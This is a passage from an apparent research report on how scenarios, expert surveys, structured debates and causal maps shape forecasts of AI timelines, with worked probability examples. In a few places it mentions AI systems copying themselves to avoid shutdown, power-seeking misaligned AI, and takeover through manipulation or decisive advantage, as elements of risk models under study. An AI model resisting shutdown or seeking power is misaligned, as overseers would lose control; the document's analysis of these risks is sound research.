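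The scenarios made the forecasts worse. The average error was 16.9 units without scenarios, 24.3 with the mild pair and 23.4 with the strong pair, a difference of roughly 0.8 to 1 standard deviation. The scenarios also didn't make students allow for more variation in demand, which nearly all of them underestimated. Goodwin and colleagues think the students believed whichever scenario seemed to explain the latest sales figure, such as the best case after a rise, and discounted the other.

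The researchers had generated the sales figures as random variation around a constant 125 units, so the scenarios contained no useful information and could only distract. Real scenarios may contain useful information, but the same error could easily occur with AI. Someone who reads a takeoff scenario and a plateau scenario just after an impressive new model comes out may remember only the takeoff scenario.

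A second scenario can even strengthen the effect of the first. In the two experiments in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people made more extreme and more confident forecasts from a scenario when they had also seen its opposite. Organisers who present a utopia beside a catastrophe may therefore make participants' forecasts from both more extreme.

The best evidence for scenarios comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned about 1,600 volunteers to 45 minutes of training in either scenarios or probability, or to no training. Some forecasters worked alone, some worked alone but could see other people's forecasts, and some worked in teams. The researchers graded them by Brier score, the sum of the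 squared gaps between the probabilities they gave and what happened, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). The table gives the simple average across the three ways of working, for questions that stayed open at least a month.

| Training | Forecasts in first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenarios | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

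Scenario training improved accuracy by about 0.2 standard deviations over the year, judging by the published test statistics. Most of the gain came in the first week, when forecasters had the least news. Probability training improved accuracy more, and the researchers dropped scenario training from the second year.

This is better evidence for a particular kind of teaching than for reading scenarios. The course taught people to think of new possibilities, but also warned them against predicting too much change and against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent. The questions stayed open for about three months on average, so the tournament provides little evidence about forecasts for 2040.

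### Why detail makes a story feel likelier

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call it perhaps the simplest law of probability that two things cannot both happen more often than either one happens:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Breaking this rule is called the conjunction fallacy. People commit it because a combination of events can fit their picture of a situation better than one of the events alone.

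Take a scenario for the European negotiators with three steps. By 2029, AI does most AI research, which someone thinks 70 per cent likely. If that happens, they think it 70 per cent likely that an American company reaches AGI within a year. If both happen, they think it 70 per cent likely that the US restricts foreign access. The probability of the whole story is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343

or about 34 per cent. Every step is more likely than not, yet the story will probably not come true. Suppose the writer adds that the US announces the restrictions in the name of national security, which is 90 per cent likely given everything else. The story now has a motive and is more convincing, but its probability has fallen to 31 per cent.

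People often overestimate the probability that several events will all happen (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013, *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*). One hypothesis is that they roughly average the separate probabilities instead of multiplying them. For three independent steps with a probability of 70 per cent each, averaging gives 70 per cent, about twice the correct answer of 34 per cent. A detailed story such as *AI 2027* has dozens of steps, so even readers who find each one plausible should give the exact sequence a very low probability. Its general direction can still be likely, because many other sequences lead the same way.

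People make a related error when they divide a possibility into parts and give the parts probabilities that add up to more than they gave the whole. Someone might give AGI by 2035 a 50 per cent chance. Asked separately about three mutually exclusive routes to it, they might give 30 per cent to larger versions of current models, 25 per cent to a new design and 20 per cent to a secret government project, a total of 75 per cent. Psychologists call this unpacking. People think of reasons for each route as they consider it, and don't lower their estimates for the others enough.

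Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, spent two decades scoring political experts' predictions. According to LeCompte's review of his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, he found that imagining a scenario made it seem likelier, especially if it involved change. Experts could give alternative futures probabilities that added up to well over 100 per cent, and more detail made this worse. Limited evidence suggested that scenario exercises also made forecasts less accurate.

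People can have good reason to raise their estimate of a scenario's probability after hearing about it, for example if they had never considered a government project before. But a total above 100 per cent must be wrong. Scaling the numbers down to 100 corrects the arithmetic but still favours the futures that the organisers described in most detail. The Ottawa workshop's emphasis on superintelligence, for example, could by itself have made superintelligence seem more likely. Asking participants for probabilities before they saw the scenarios would have helped to detect this.

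### How considering several futures can help

People tend to be overconfident partly because they look for reasons to support the answer they have already chosen. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, tested a remedy by having people list reasons for and against each of two answers before choosing one and estimating the chance that it was right. *Known Unknowns* (2015) cites their work as evidence that considering the alternative reduces overconfidence, and mentions appointing a devil's advocate as another way to do this. Writing a scenario in which AI stalls makes someone who expects AGI in 2028 look for reasons they would otherwise overlook.

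Schoemaker suggests that scenarios work by using one bias to offset another. A detailed story makes a neglected future seem more likely than it should, which offsets overconfidence in the expected one. Whether this helps depends on a person's initial estimate. An official who gives AGI before 2035 a 2 per cent chance may come closer to the truth if a vivid story raises this to 15 per cent, but the same story may move an official who already gives it 50 per cent further from the truth.

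The people who most need to reconsider their views seem to change them least in response to scenarios. Tetlock divided experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and criticise their own. Foxes were the better forecasters, but imagining scenarios inflated their probability estimates more than it inflated those of hedgehogs. At the port, Phadnis and colleagues found that a single scenario changed only 37 per cent of the judgements experts had been certain about, compared with 71 per cent of all judgements. Some of the experts who were certain may have had no reason to change, because the scenario matched what they already expected.

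### Experiments with AI scenarios

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came closest to testing an AI scenario on experts. Field surveyed 111 people with experience or training in machine learning and randomly gave each of them one of four short texts. One was a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, two were warnings by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy, and the fourth was an ordinary news article that did not mention AGI. Participants rated nine statements before and after reading, including "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about".

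Concern about AI rose slightly, but Field found no significant effect of any text. One reader complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, because only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text. Comparing final answers between groups of that size reliably detects only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, roughly one point on the five-point scale. Comparing how much each person's view changed is more sensitive. The reading also took less than five minutes, and a day-long workshop might have a larger effect.

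*The As-If Machine* (2026) tested a stronger treatment on other subjects. Each participant worked with an AI system to build a personal simulation of a distant risk. The AI supplied the plot and physical detail, and the participant supplied their own viewpoint and feelings. Compared with a written vignette, the simulation shifted attitudes to satellite cybersecurity policy by 0.54 standard deviations, but attitudes to science funding by only 0.16. People may already have had firmer views on science funding. If so, scenarios about AI would most influence officials who have not yet formed a view. The shift does not show that judgement improved, because a simulation can be just as vivid when the risk is unlikely.

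Field did not ask when AGI would arrive. A late-2026 search of research preprints found no trial that recorded people's AI timelines before and after a scenario or tabletop exercise, though one may exist elsewhere.

### A feasible trial

Organisers could run such a trial without much difficulty by randomly assigning participants to discuss one scenario, several scenarios, or a briefing that gives the same facts without a story. All three groups would spend the same time in discussion, so that talking to colleagues could not explain a difference between them.

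Half of the participants given one scenario would get a fast takeoff and the other half a plateau. If the first group moved their predicted dates earlier and the second group moved theirs later, the organisers' choice of scenario would be determining the direction of the change. Averaging the two groups would hide this effect because the shifts would cancel out.

Participants would answer the same questions before the session, straight afterwards and six months later:

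- How likely is it that AI can do certain specified tasks by 2030, 2035 and 2045?
- How likely is each of several futures that exclude one another? Participants would enter these separately, so that researchers could see whether the total exceeds 100 per cent.
- Should the EU build the computing centres now, wait for an agreed trigger, or not build them?
- What evidence would change that choice?

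Participants would also forecast figures due to be published within those six months, such as benchmark scores or chip exports. Without forecasts that can be checked, the trial could show that participants changed their minds but not that they became more accurate.

An experiment needs more people to detect a smaller effect. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, each group needs about 15.7/d² people. An effect of 0.3 standard deviations therefore requires about 175 people per group. If people's first answers correlate at 0.7 with their later ones, adjusting for the first answers reduces this to about 90.

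Participants in the same session influence one another, so the trial would need still more people. If each session had 13 people, and a tenth of the variation in answers came from which session they attended, each of the three groups would need about 2.2 times as many people, or 15 sessions. The whole trial would take 45 sessions, fewer than the number of AGI exercises RAND has already run.

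## Expert surveys and structured debates about timelines

A survey can reach thousands of experts who would never attend a workshop, and each of them answers without hearing colleagues' views first. If the organisers publish the full spread of answers, readers can see how much the experts disagree. But most readers see only one year or one percentage, which depends on how the question was worded and how the answers were combined, as well as on what the experts believe. A structured debate involves far fewer people, but gives them weeks to find out why they disagree.

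### Tasks and occupations

In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal answered questions about the future of AI. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report their forecasts for two milestones. Both concern what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them:

- HLMI: unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
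- Full automation of labour: for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers.

The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. These dates should be close, because occupations are made up of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

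Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but the questions differed in two other ways. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who received the question about full automation had first forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is hard to automate may well choose a later date.

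A second experiment within the survey changed only the form of the answer. Half the respondents gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, and the other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The 50 per cent point was 34 years away (2057) in the first group and 17 years away (2040) in the second. The published 2047 combines the two groups, so it partly reflects the decision to split respondents evenly between them. Two researchers with identical beliefs could appear to disagree by 17 years because they saw different versions of the question.

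These figures are out of date. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still called this the most recent large expert survey, but respondents answered it in 2023, when opinion was already changing fast. The forecast date for HLMI was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, and the date for full automation was 48 years earlier. Respondents also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could routinely prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals, but AI was already proving new theorems in 2026.

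The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a newer median of 2030 for HLMI, among people who had taken part in a forecasting exercise about 2025. This is 17 years earlier than the 2023 survey's figure, but it does not show that the researchers in that survey have shortened their timelines by that much. The newer participants were volunteers, and their definition of HLMI covered only cognitive tasks, which excludes plumbing and surgery.

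### Turning many forecasts into one date

Each respondent to the 2023 survey gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, using the gamma distribution, which statisticians often use for waiting times. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that person i gives to HLMI by year t, the combined forecast is the average of all n people's curves:

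F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The headline year is the one in which F(t) reaches 50 per cent.

The median year of an averaged forecast can hide disagreement among experts. Suppose ten experts forecast when AGI will arrive. Five give a 10 per cent chance by 2028, 50 per cent by 2030 and 90 per cent by 2032. The other five give the same chances by 2068, 2070 and 2072. The average curve climbs to about 50 per cent in the early 2030s and stays there for more than thirty years, so almost any year in that period could serve as the median. If one expert moves from the late group to the early one, the median moves to the early 2030s, even though the other nine have not changed their forecasts.

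Another method takes separate medians of everyone's 10, 50 and 90 per cent dates. For the same ten experts, this gives 2048, 2050 and 2052. The result looks like a confident forecast of AGI around 2050, which all ten would reject.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) combined economists' forecasts of American economic growth in two ways. The forecasts for annual growth in the late 2020s if AI progressed rapidly ran from 1.2 to 5.5 per cent when the team took the median of each percentile, and from 1.2 to 6.4 per cent when it averaged whole probability distributions. The team used the narrower range for its main results, citing evidence that it may be more accurate, and the wider range to show disagreement. A planner who wants to know which futures experts take seriously needs the wider range.

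Even the average curve doesn't show how much researchers disagree. The 2023 survey gave HLMI a 10 per cent chance by 2027, which could mean that everyone thought it unlikely or that a tenth of researchers were sure of it. Grace and colleagues plotted a random sample of individual curves, and these vary widely. They also warn that the confidence band around the average was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people answered, not because they agreed more.

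### The panel's three scenarios

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying the same group of people repeatedly. Unlike surveys that draw a new sample each time, this shows which respondents have changed their minds. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

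The first survey described three versions of 2030:

- Slow: AI is a useful assistant. It can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload a dishwasher in some homes.
- Moderate: AI is an effective collaborator. It can handle nearly all five-day programming jobs, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people do.
- Rapid: AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and can compress years of research into months or days.

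The institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, said that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of the rapid scenario and a 28 per cent chance of the slow one. But the experts had estimated what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as "best matching" the general level of AI progress, not how likely each scenario was.

Yarrow Bouchard objected to this in November 2025, arguing in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that a scenario can be the closest match without coming true. If AI had stopped improving in 2025, "slow" would still have been the closest of the three scenarios, so the 28 per cent includes futures with much less progress than the slow scenario describes.

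Bouchard also thought the slow scenario already described something close to AGI. Placing it at the bottom of the scale might lead people to treat large advances as the minimum to expect. Bouchard would have made the lowest option a scenario in which AI stagnates or improves only modestly.

A later addition to the post raised the separate problem that a share of votes is not a probability. Someone who is 51 per cent sure that 30 per cent of the panel will choose "slow" gives the same answer as someone who is 99 per cent sure.

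The arithmetic supports Bouchard on votes. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a probability p, expects a share a of colleagues to choose "rapid" if it happens, and expects a share b to choose it if it does not. The share they should expect is

p × a + (1 − p) × b

With p at 10 per cent, a at 90 per cent and b at 10 per cent, the answer is 18 per cent, nearly twice the panellist's own probability. Some panellists may have skipped this calculation and given their own probability instead. At least one later admitted misreading the question. The published average therefore probably mixes answers to different questions.

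Connacher Murphy, an author of the panel's report, replied that the instructions had told panellists to choose the closest scenario even if none fitted well, and that panellists could understand this. Other questions covered extreme outcomes, so this one was not meant to measure them, and adding more scenarios would have made a long survey longer. Asking about future votes also lets the institute score the answers in 2030, even if people still disagree about what happened. Murphy answered the objection that the slow scenario was too demanding by saying that some people thought AI had already achieved it.

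Another defender, Benjamin Tereick, had recommended a large grant to the institute. He argued that the answers showed no sign of distortion from the wording, since experts would have put more weight on the slow scenario if they had thought it such a high bar. Bouchard answered that you can't tell how much a question's wording matters from one version of it, and pointed to the 69-year gap in the 2023 survey. Bouchard's reply is a good one, because only a second version, with a stagnation scenario at the bottom, would test the objection.

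Events since then have made the slow scenario look less demanding for software and research than Bouchard believed. By February 2026, leading models could complete 12-hour software tasks about half the time, and those tasks are longer than the scenario's day-long programming jobs. In the slow scenario, AI also "rarely" solves difficult problems in new ways, which understates what AI achieved in mathematics in 2026. Household robots support Bouchard's view better, since Bouchard noted that Metaculus forecasters did not expect a reliable one until mid-2032. A panellist who expects fast progress in software and slow progress in robotics has no suitable scenario to choose.

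By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected its report and launch post to say that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It maintained that the problem, in one of 18 questions, had little effect on its overall findings. The correction is accurate, but it doesn't tell readers how likely experts think rapid progress is, which is probably what they wanted to know.

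### Disagreement about pace and about effects

Karger and colleagues came closer to getting that number between October 2025 and February 2026. They used the same three scenarios but asked people for the probability that a panel of experts would judge each one the best match.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 38% | 46% | 16% |
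| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| General public | 41% | 41% | 18% |

The figures for rapid progress are lower than the panel's 23 per cent, as expected from the arithmetic about votes. However, they came from different people a few months later, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording.

People within each group disagree a great deal, even though the groups' averages are similar. The AI experts gave the slow scenario 38 per cent on average, which is far from many of their individual views. A quarter of them gave it 16.5 per cent or less, and another quarter gave it at least 60 per cent.

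The most useful part of this survey for policy is a question in which Karger and colleagues asked people to assume that the rapid scenario had come true by 2030 and then forecast economic growth. Even with this shared assumption, forecasts differed widely. For the late 2040s, the middle half of AI experts' forecasts ran from 3.1 to 10 per cent a year, and the middle half of economists' from 3 to 4.5 per cent. In the team's breakdown of the disagreement about long-run economic outcomes, beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI contributed more than beliefs about how soon it would arrive.

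This suggests that agreement on a date would settle less than many people hope, at least for economic policy. The result needs some caution, however, because only 147 of the 4,866 experts the team contacted completed the survey, which took about eight hours. The scenarios also stop at 2030, so two people who both assume slow progress until then may expect very different AI in 2045, and the calculation would count that difference as a disagreement about economic effects.

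### The panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute asked directly about AGI in its eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The panel's median date of 2050 comes from this survey and is conditional. The institute first asked for the probability that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed, and the median expert gave 80 per cent. It then asked when this would happen if it did. The median answers were a 25 per cent chance by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065.

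These answers imply a 40 per cent overall probability of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), rising to 50 per cent only in the late 2050s. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047.

Experts and superforecasters had both raised their expectations of AI since the first survey. Respondents rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where 7 is comparable to credit cards, 8 to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. The public's average barely changed, so its gap with the experts grew.

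The panel's short-term forecasts have been too cautious in the cases that can be checked so far. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, although the problems change over time and later sets may be harder. In the eighth survey, experts forecast that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80 per cent reliability. Before that survey closed, METR had already published a result of 3.1 hours.

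These misses are a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, but they don't show by how much. An expert can underestimate programming scores and still be right that the last tenth of office work will take decades to automate. The ninth survey, which the institute describes in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, moved on to catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions on AI models.

### Eight weeks of argument

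Surveys rarely let experts question one another. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more demanding method, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. An earlier forecasting tournament had left AI specialists and superforecasters far apart on the risks of AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the project, which recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement recommended the specialists who made up the concerned group.

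For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. Sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and concerned participants a median of 31. They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a comparable disaster) by 2100. The median forecast fell from 25 to 20 per cent among concerned participants and rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent among sceptics. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the arguments.

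Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. Both groups gave about a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. A survey limited to the arrival of capable AI by 2100 would have missed this disagreement.

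The participants also searched for cruxes that events would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that a top crux would, on average, close about 5 per cent of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of 20.

An invented example shows why even a relevant question can have so little effect:

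| | Chance that testers find the ability by 2030 | Risk of catastrophe if they do | Risk if they do not | Risk overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 80% | 20.5% | 18% | 20% |
| Sceptic | 20% | 0.4% | 0.025% | 0.1% |

The gap starts at 19.9 points. If testers find the ability, the sceptic's estimate quadruples, but the gap still grows slightly, to 20.1 points. The concerned person had mostly expected the discovery already, and the sceptic doubts that it would lead to catastrophe. If testers do not find it, the gap shrinks to about 18 points. An observer who thinks both results equally likely should expect a gap of about 19 points, roughly 4 per cent smaller than at the start.

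Measuring the gap in percentage points also makes the sceptics look more stubborn than they are. A rise from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent is only 0.3 points, but it quadruples the estimate and could matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to pay for a safety measure.

### Whether evidence will settle the dispute

The collaboration suggests that experts may still disagree after long discussion. It involved only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed strongly, and had no comparison group, so it cannot show that discussion never works. But the participants had far more time than a one-day workshop allows, and they understood their opponents.

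Near-term evidence may change participants' minds more than they predicted, since people are not always good at foreseeing what will persuade them. The panel's experts and superforecasters moved closer together on AI's importance within nine months. But evidence can also shift everyone's timelines without narrowing the disagreement, or fail to favour either side. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later forecast the events of 2025 about equally well. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

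The two groups in the collaboration would also revise their views in response to different evidence. The concerned participants cared most about progress in making AI systems safe, while the sceptics wanted to see lethal technologies or real demonstrations of AI seeking power. Economic effects and many of the usual capability measures, which dominate public arguments about timelines, would do little to change either group's views. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

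European negotiators who must decide about computing centres in 2028 cannot wait for cruxes that resolve in 2030 and may close only a twentieth of the gap between experts' forecasts. They could learn more from a survey that asked each expert whether the centres would be worth building if AGI arrived in 2030, 2040 or 2060, because experts who disagree about the date might give the same answers.

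## Causal maps of the disagreement

After eight weeks of argument, the concerned participants and the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration could summarise each other's case, but they had no shared picture of how the arguments fitted together. A causal map is meant to provide one. It breaks a large question into smaller ones, uses arrows to show which answers bear on which, and can give each answer a probability. Two people who disagree about the outcome can then look for the smaller question they disagree on. The most direct attempt in AI is the Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project of 2021 and 2022, which tried to put the whole dispute about catastrophic risk, including timelines, into one formal structure.

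### From a diagram to a software model

The project grew out of a diagram in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019). The diagram maps the main disputes about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to reliably do what its overseer intends. One box covers whether contemporary machine learning will scale to AGI without fundamental changes. Someone who thinks it will has good reason to work on making today's systems safe, while someone who doubts it may prefer research into the foundations of intelligence.

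Cottier and Shah meant their arrows as "flows of evidence or soft relations", and warned readers not to follow them blindly. They left out premises that AI safety researchers seemed to agree on, so an outsider who rejects one of those premises will not find that objection in the diagram. One reader pointed out that the diagram also omits deliberate misuse of AI and social questions, such as whether AI researchers will be cautious without outside pressure. An official would probably want a diagram that covers both misuse and these social questions.

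The MTAIR team, which Cottier joined, added more hypotheses and newer research and rebuilt the map in Analytica, a program for decision models. The team called this version preliminary and asked for criticism in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, a series of posts that began in August 2021. The map has three basic elements:

- A node is a question or a quantity, such as whether current methods suffice for HLMI or what computing power will cost in 2030.
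- A link is an arrow between two nodes. It means that learning about one would change your estimate of the other, though one need not cause the other.
- A conditional probability is the chance of one thing if another is true, such as the chance of HLMI by 2035 if current methods suffice.

Because its arrows cannot form a loop, the map cannot show early AI boosting economic growth, which then pays for better AI. Models that run year by year can show this feedback.

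### What the map contains

The team's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), starts with analogies and prior beliefs about intelligence. Evidence from evolution, the brain, human culture, machine learning and the history of AI informs a judgement about how hard it is to improve a system already near human level. For example, the economist Robin Hanson argues that if machine learning advanced in sudden leaps, a few breakthrough papers would receive an unusually large share of citations. The model treats the truth of such a claim and its relevance as separate questions, so it can also represent disagreement between people who agree on how citations are distributed but not on what this implies for future AI.

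The next part concerns paths to HLMI, which the team defines as machines that can do almost all economically relevant information-processing tasks, or quickly learn to do them. In *Paths To High-Level Machine Intelligence*, Daniel Eth (2021) describes three ways to estimate when HLMI will arrive. The most detailed divides a project's likely budget by the price of computing power to find how much it could buy, then compares that amount with what each of seven routes to HLMI would need. The routes include deep learning with ordinary improvements, simulated evolution and a software copy of a human brain, and the arrival date is set by whichever route succeeds first.

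A second method ignores how AI works and looks at the record of comparable efforts. The team sketched this with three projects: nuclear energy and the internet, which succeeded, and a cure for cancer, which has not. Scientists spent about 88 years on them in total, so the success rate is 2/88, or about 2.3 per cent a year. A long run of failure suggests that a problem is hard, so the chance of success in a given year falls over time:

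P = 1 / (Y + m)

Here Y is the number of years people have been trying, and m, which is 44 in this example, comes from the initial success rate. If work on HLMI began in 1956, the chance for 2022 is 1/(66 + 44), or 0.9 per cent. The cumulative chance from 2022 to 2035 is about 11 per cent. A comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions instead gives 0.3 per cent for 2022, so the estimate depends heavily on which past events someone considers similar.

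The remaining method extrapolates the rate of automation and progress in the branches of AI. The model then takes a weighted average of the three methods. Like an average of survey answers, this can produce a date that none of the methods supports, but users can see and change the weights.

The takeoff part, which the team explains in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, replaces "fast or slow?" with four questions. They are whether AI that improves AI will set off an intelligence explosion, whether capability could jump suddenly even without one, how fast the economy will grow, and whether many systems or only a few will have the new capability. Bostrom and Christiano define a slow takeoff differently, but both could answer all four questions without first agreeing on a definition.

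After parts on whether trained systems develop goals of their own and on what safety research might achieve, the map ends with failure modes. In some, a misaligned HLMI or the people directing one gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. In others, nobody does, but humanity loses control to many systems at once, or competition destroys most of what people value. The date of HLMI matters here because it determines how long safety researchers have to prepare, and a faster takeoff leaves less time to correct mistakes. The team admits that the map's yes-or-no logic is too crude for this part, and that the map ignores the possibility of recovering from a temporary loss of control.

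The structure was far more complete than the numbers. The software could already recalculate results when a user entered new values, and the team had worked out formulas for hardware and several of the routes. But the team had not yet added the probability distributions it planned for how much computing power HLMI would need, and it had no good way to estimate when researchers would solve the software problems on some routes. It also still had to do most of the work of collecting experts' probabilities.

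### Two people and two questions

A map with only two inputs shows how the method is meant to work. Suppose that HLMI by 2035 depends on whether current methods suffice (S) and whether investment continues (I), and that everyone accepts these conditional probabilities:

| Chance of HLMI by 2035 | Investment continues | Investment does not continue |
|---|---|---|
| Current methods suffice | 80% | 40% |
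| Current methods do not suffice | 20% | 5% |

Clara and Tom both think investment is 70 per cent likely to continue. They also treat S and I as independent, meaning that the answer to one would tell them nothing about the other. If current methods suffice, the chance of HLMI by 2035 is

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68

and if they do not, it is

0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.155

Clara gives S an 80 per cent chance and Tom gives it 20 per cent. Their forecasts are therefore

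Clara: 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.155 = 0.575

Tom: 0.2 × 0.68 + 0.8 × 0.155 = 0.26

or 57.5 and 26 per cent. The map has located their dispute in S. If Clara persuaded Tom that investment was certain to continue, his forecast would rise only to 32 per cent, but if he accepted her view of S, he would match her exactly. They should therefore argue about current methods.

Clara and Tom may not need to settle the argument, however. If the European negotiators would build their computing centres whenever the chance of HLMI by 2035 exceeded 20 per cent, Clara and Tom would both vote to build. At a 40 per cent threshold, their votes would differ because of S.

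### When someone rejects the map

Ines agrees with Clara about S and I but rejects the table. She thinks AI will need decades of practice in real workplaces, however good the methods and however much companies spend, and she puts the chance of HLMI by 2035 at about 10 per cent. When she enters her honest views on S and I, the map gives 57.5 per cent, the same as for Clara.

Ines could make the map produce 10 per cent by entering 0 for S and one-third for I. The map would then record her as a pessimist about both methods and investment, and Clara would waste time defending two claims that Ines already accepts. If Ines's forecast were 2 per cent, no inputs would produce it, because the table keeps every result between 5 and 80 per cent. To express her view, she has to change the table or add a node for workplace practice.

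The MTAIR project met this problem in practice. In 2023 it produced a smaller working model, described in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*. The model uses a six-step argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which developers build AI that can plan and seek power, fail to align it, and lose control of it with catastrophic results. Open Philanthropy had asked other researchers for their own probability for each step, and the model multiplies each reviewer's answers together. For a few reviewers it shows only "Null", because they were reluctant to accept how Carlsmith divided up the question. Leaving their results blank is better than inventing numbers, but a median of the other reviewers' results then leaves out the people who disagree with the structure.

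Research fellows at a workshop on the model raised more specific objections, and the map helped by giving them precise claims to reject. One step requires AI to cause about a trillion dollars of damage on the way to a takeover, which the fellows thought did not fit a quiet coup achieved through manipulation and economic pressure. They also wanted to split the alignment step in two, because some developers might build safe systems while reckless competitors did not.

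*Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, a post by the MTAIR team, distinguishes disputes over numbers, such as whether superintelligence will come by 2030 or after 2050, from disputes over structure, such as whether AI will be aligned by default or hardly ever. The team therefore wanted to study experts' concepts before asking for probabilities. An interviewer would give an expert cards with AI safety terms and ask them to sort the cards into groups, add any missing terms and explain their choices. Comparing the groups would show where experts think about the subject differently. But the team had tried the card sorting only on its own members, and had found no clear way to present the results except in long qualitative discussions.

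The team also proposed a more general safeguard called "meta-uncertainties". These are doubts about the whole exercise, such as whether anyone can forecast AI decades ahead or whether the map has the right structure, and they would lower confidence in all the results. The 2023 model includes a version that lets users give weight to broad considerations such as the poor record of past futurists. This may keep an official from trusting the model too much, but it cannot represent Ines's view, because she is quite confident in a specific objection to one table.

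### Double counting and dependence

A map can also mislead people who accept its structure if it counts the same evidence twice. MTAIR's method for weighing analogies assumes that each piece of evidence is independent of the others once you know whether AI is easy to improve near human level. Suppose someone starts with even odds that it is, then learns that the human genome is small and that the brain's cortex has a fairly uniform structure. They consider each fact twice as likely if improvement is easy as if it is not, so the method doubles the odds twice, to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. If both facts are evidence for a single point, that the brain has a simple design, the odds should double only once, to 2 to 1, or 67 per cent.

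The arguments in the 2023 model have the same problem. Its builders warn against counting the arguments for a position, because those arguments usually share assumptions.

Dependence also matters when a model multiplies steps together. Suppose half of a group of experts give each of two steps a 90 per cent chance and the other half give each step 10 per cent. The average for each step is 50 per cent, so a model that treats the answers as unrelated puts the chance of both steps at 25 per cent. But if the same experts are confident about both, their average is (0.81 + 0.01)/2, or 41 per cent. In general,

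E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

where E is an average and the covariance, cov(x, y), measures how far the two answers rise and fall together. The 2023 model leaves the covariance out, although its builders doubt that it is really zero.

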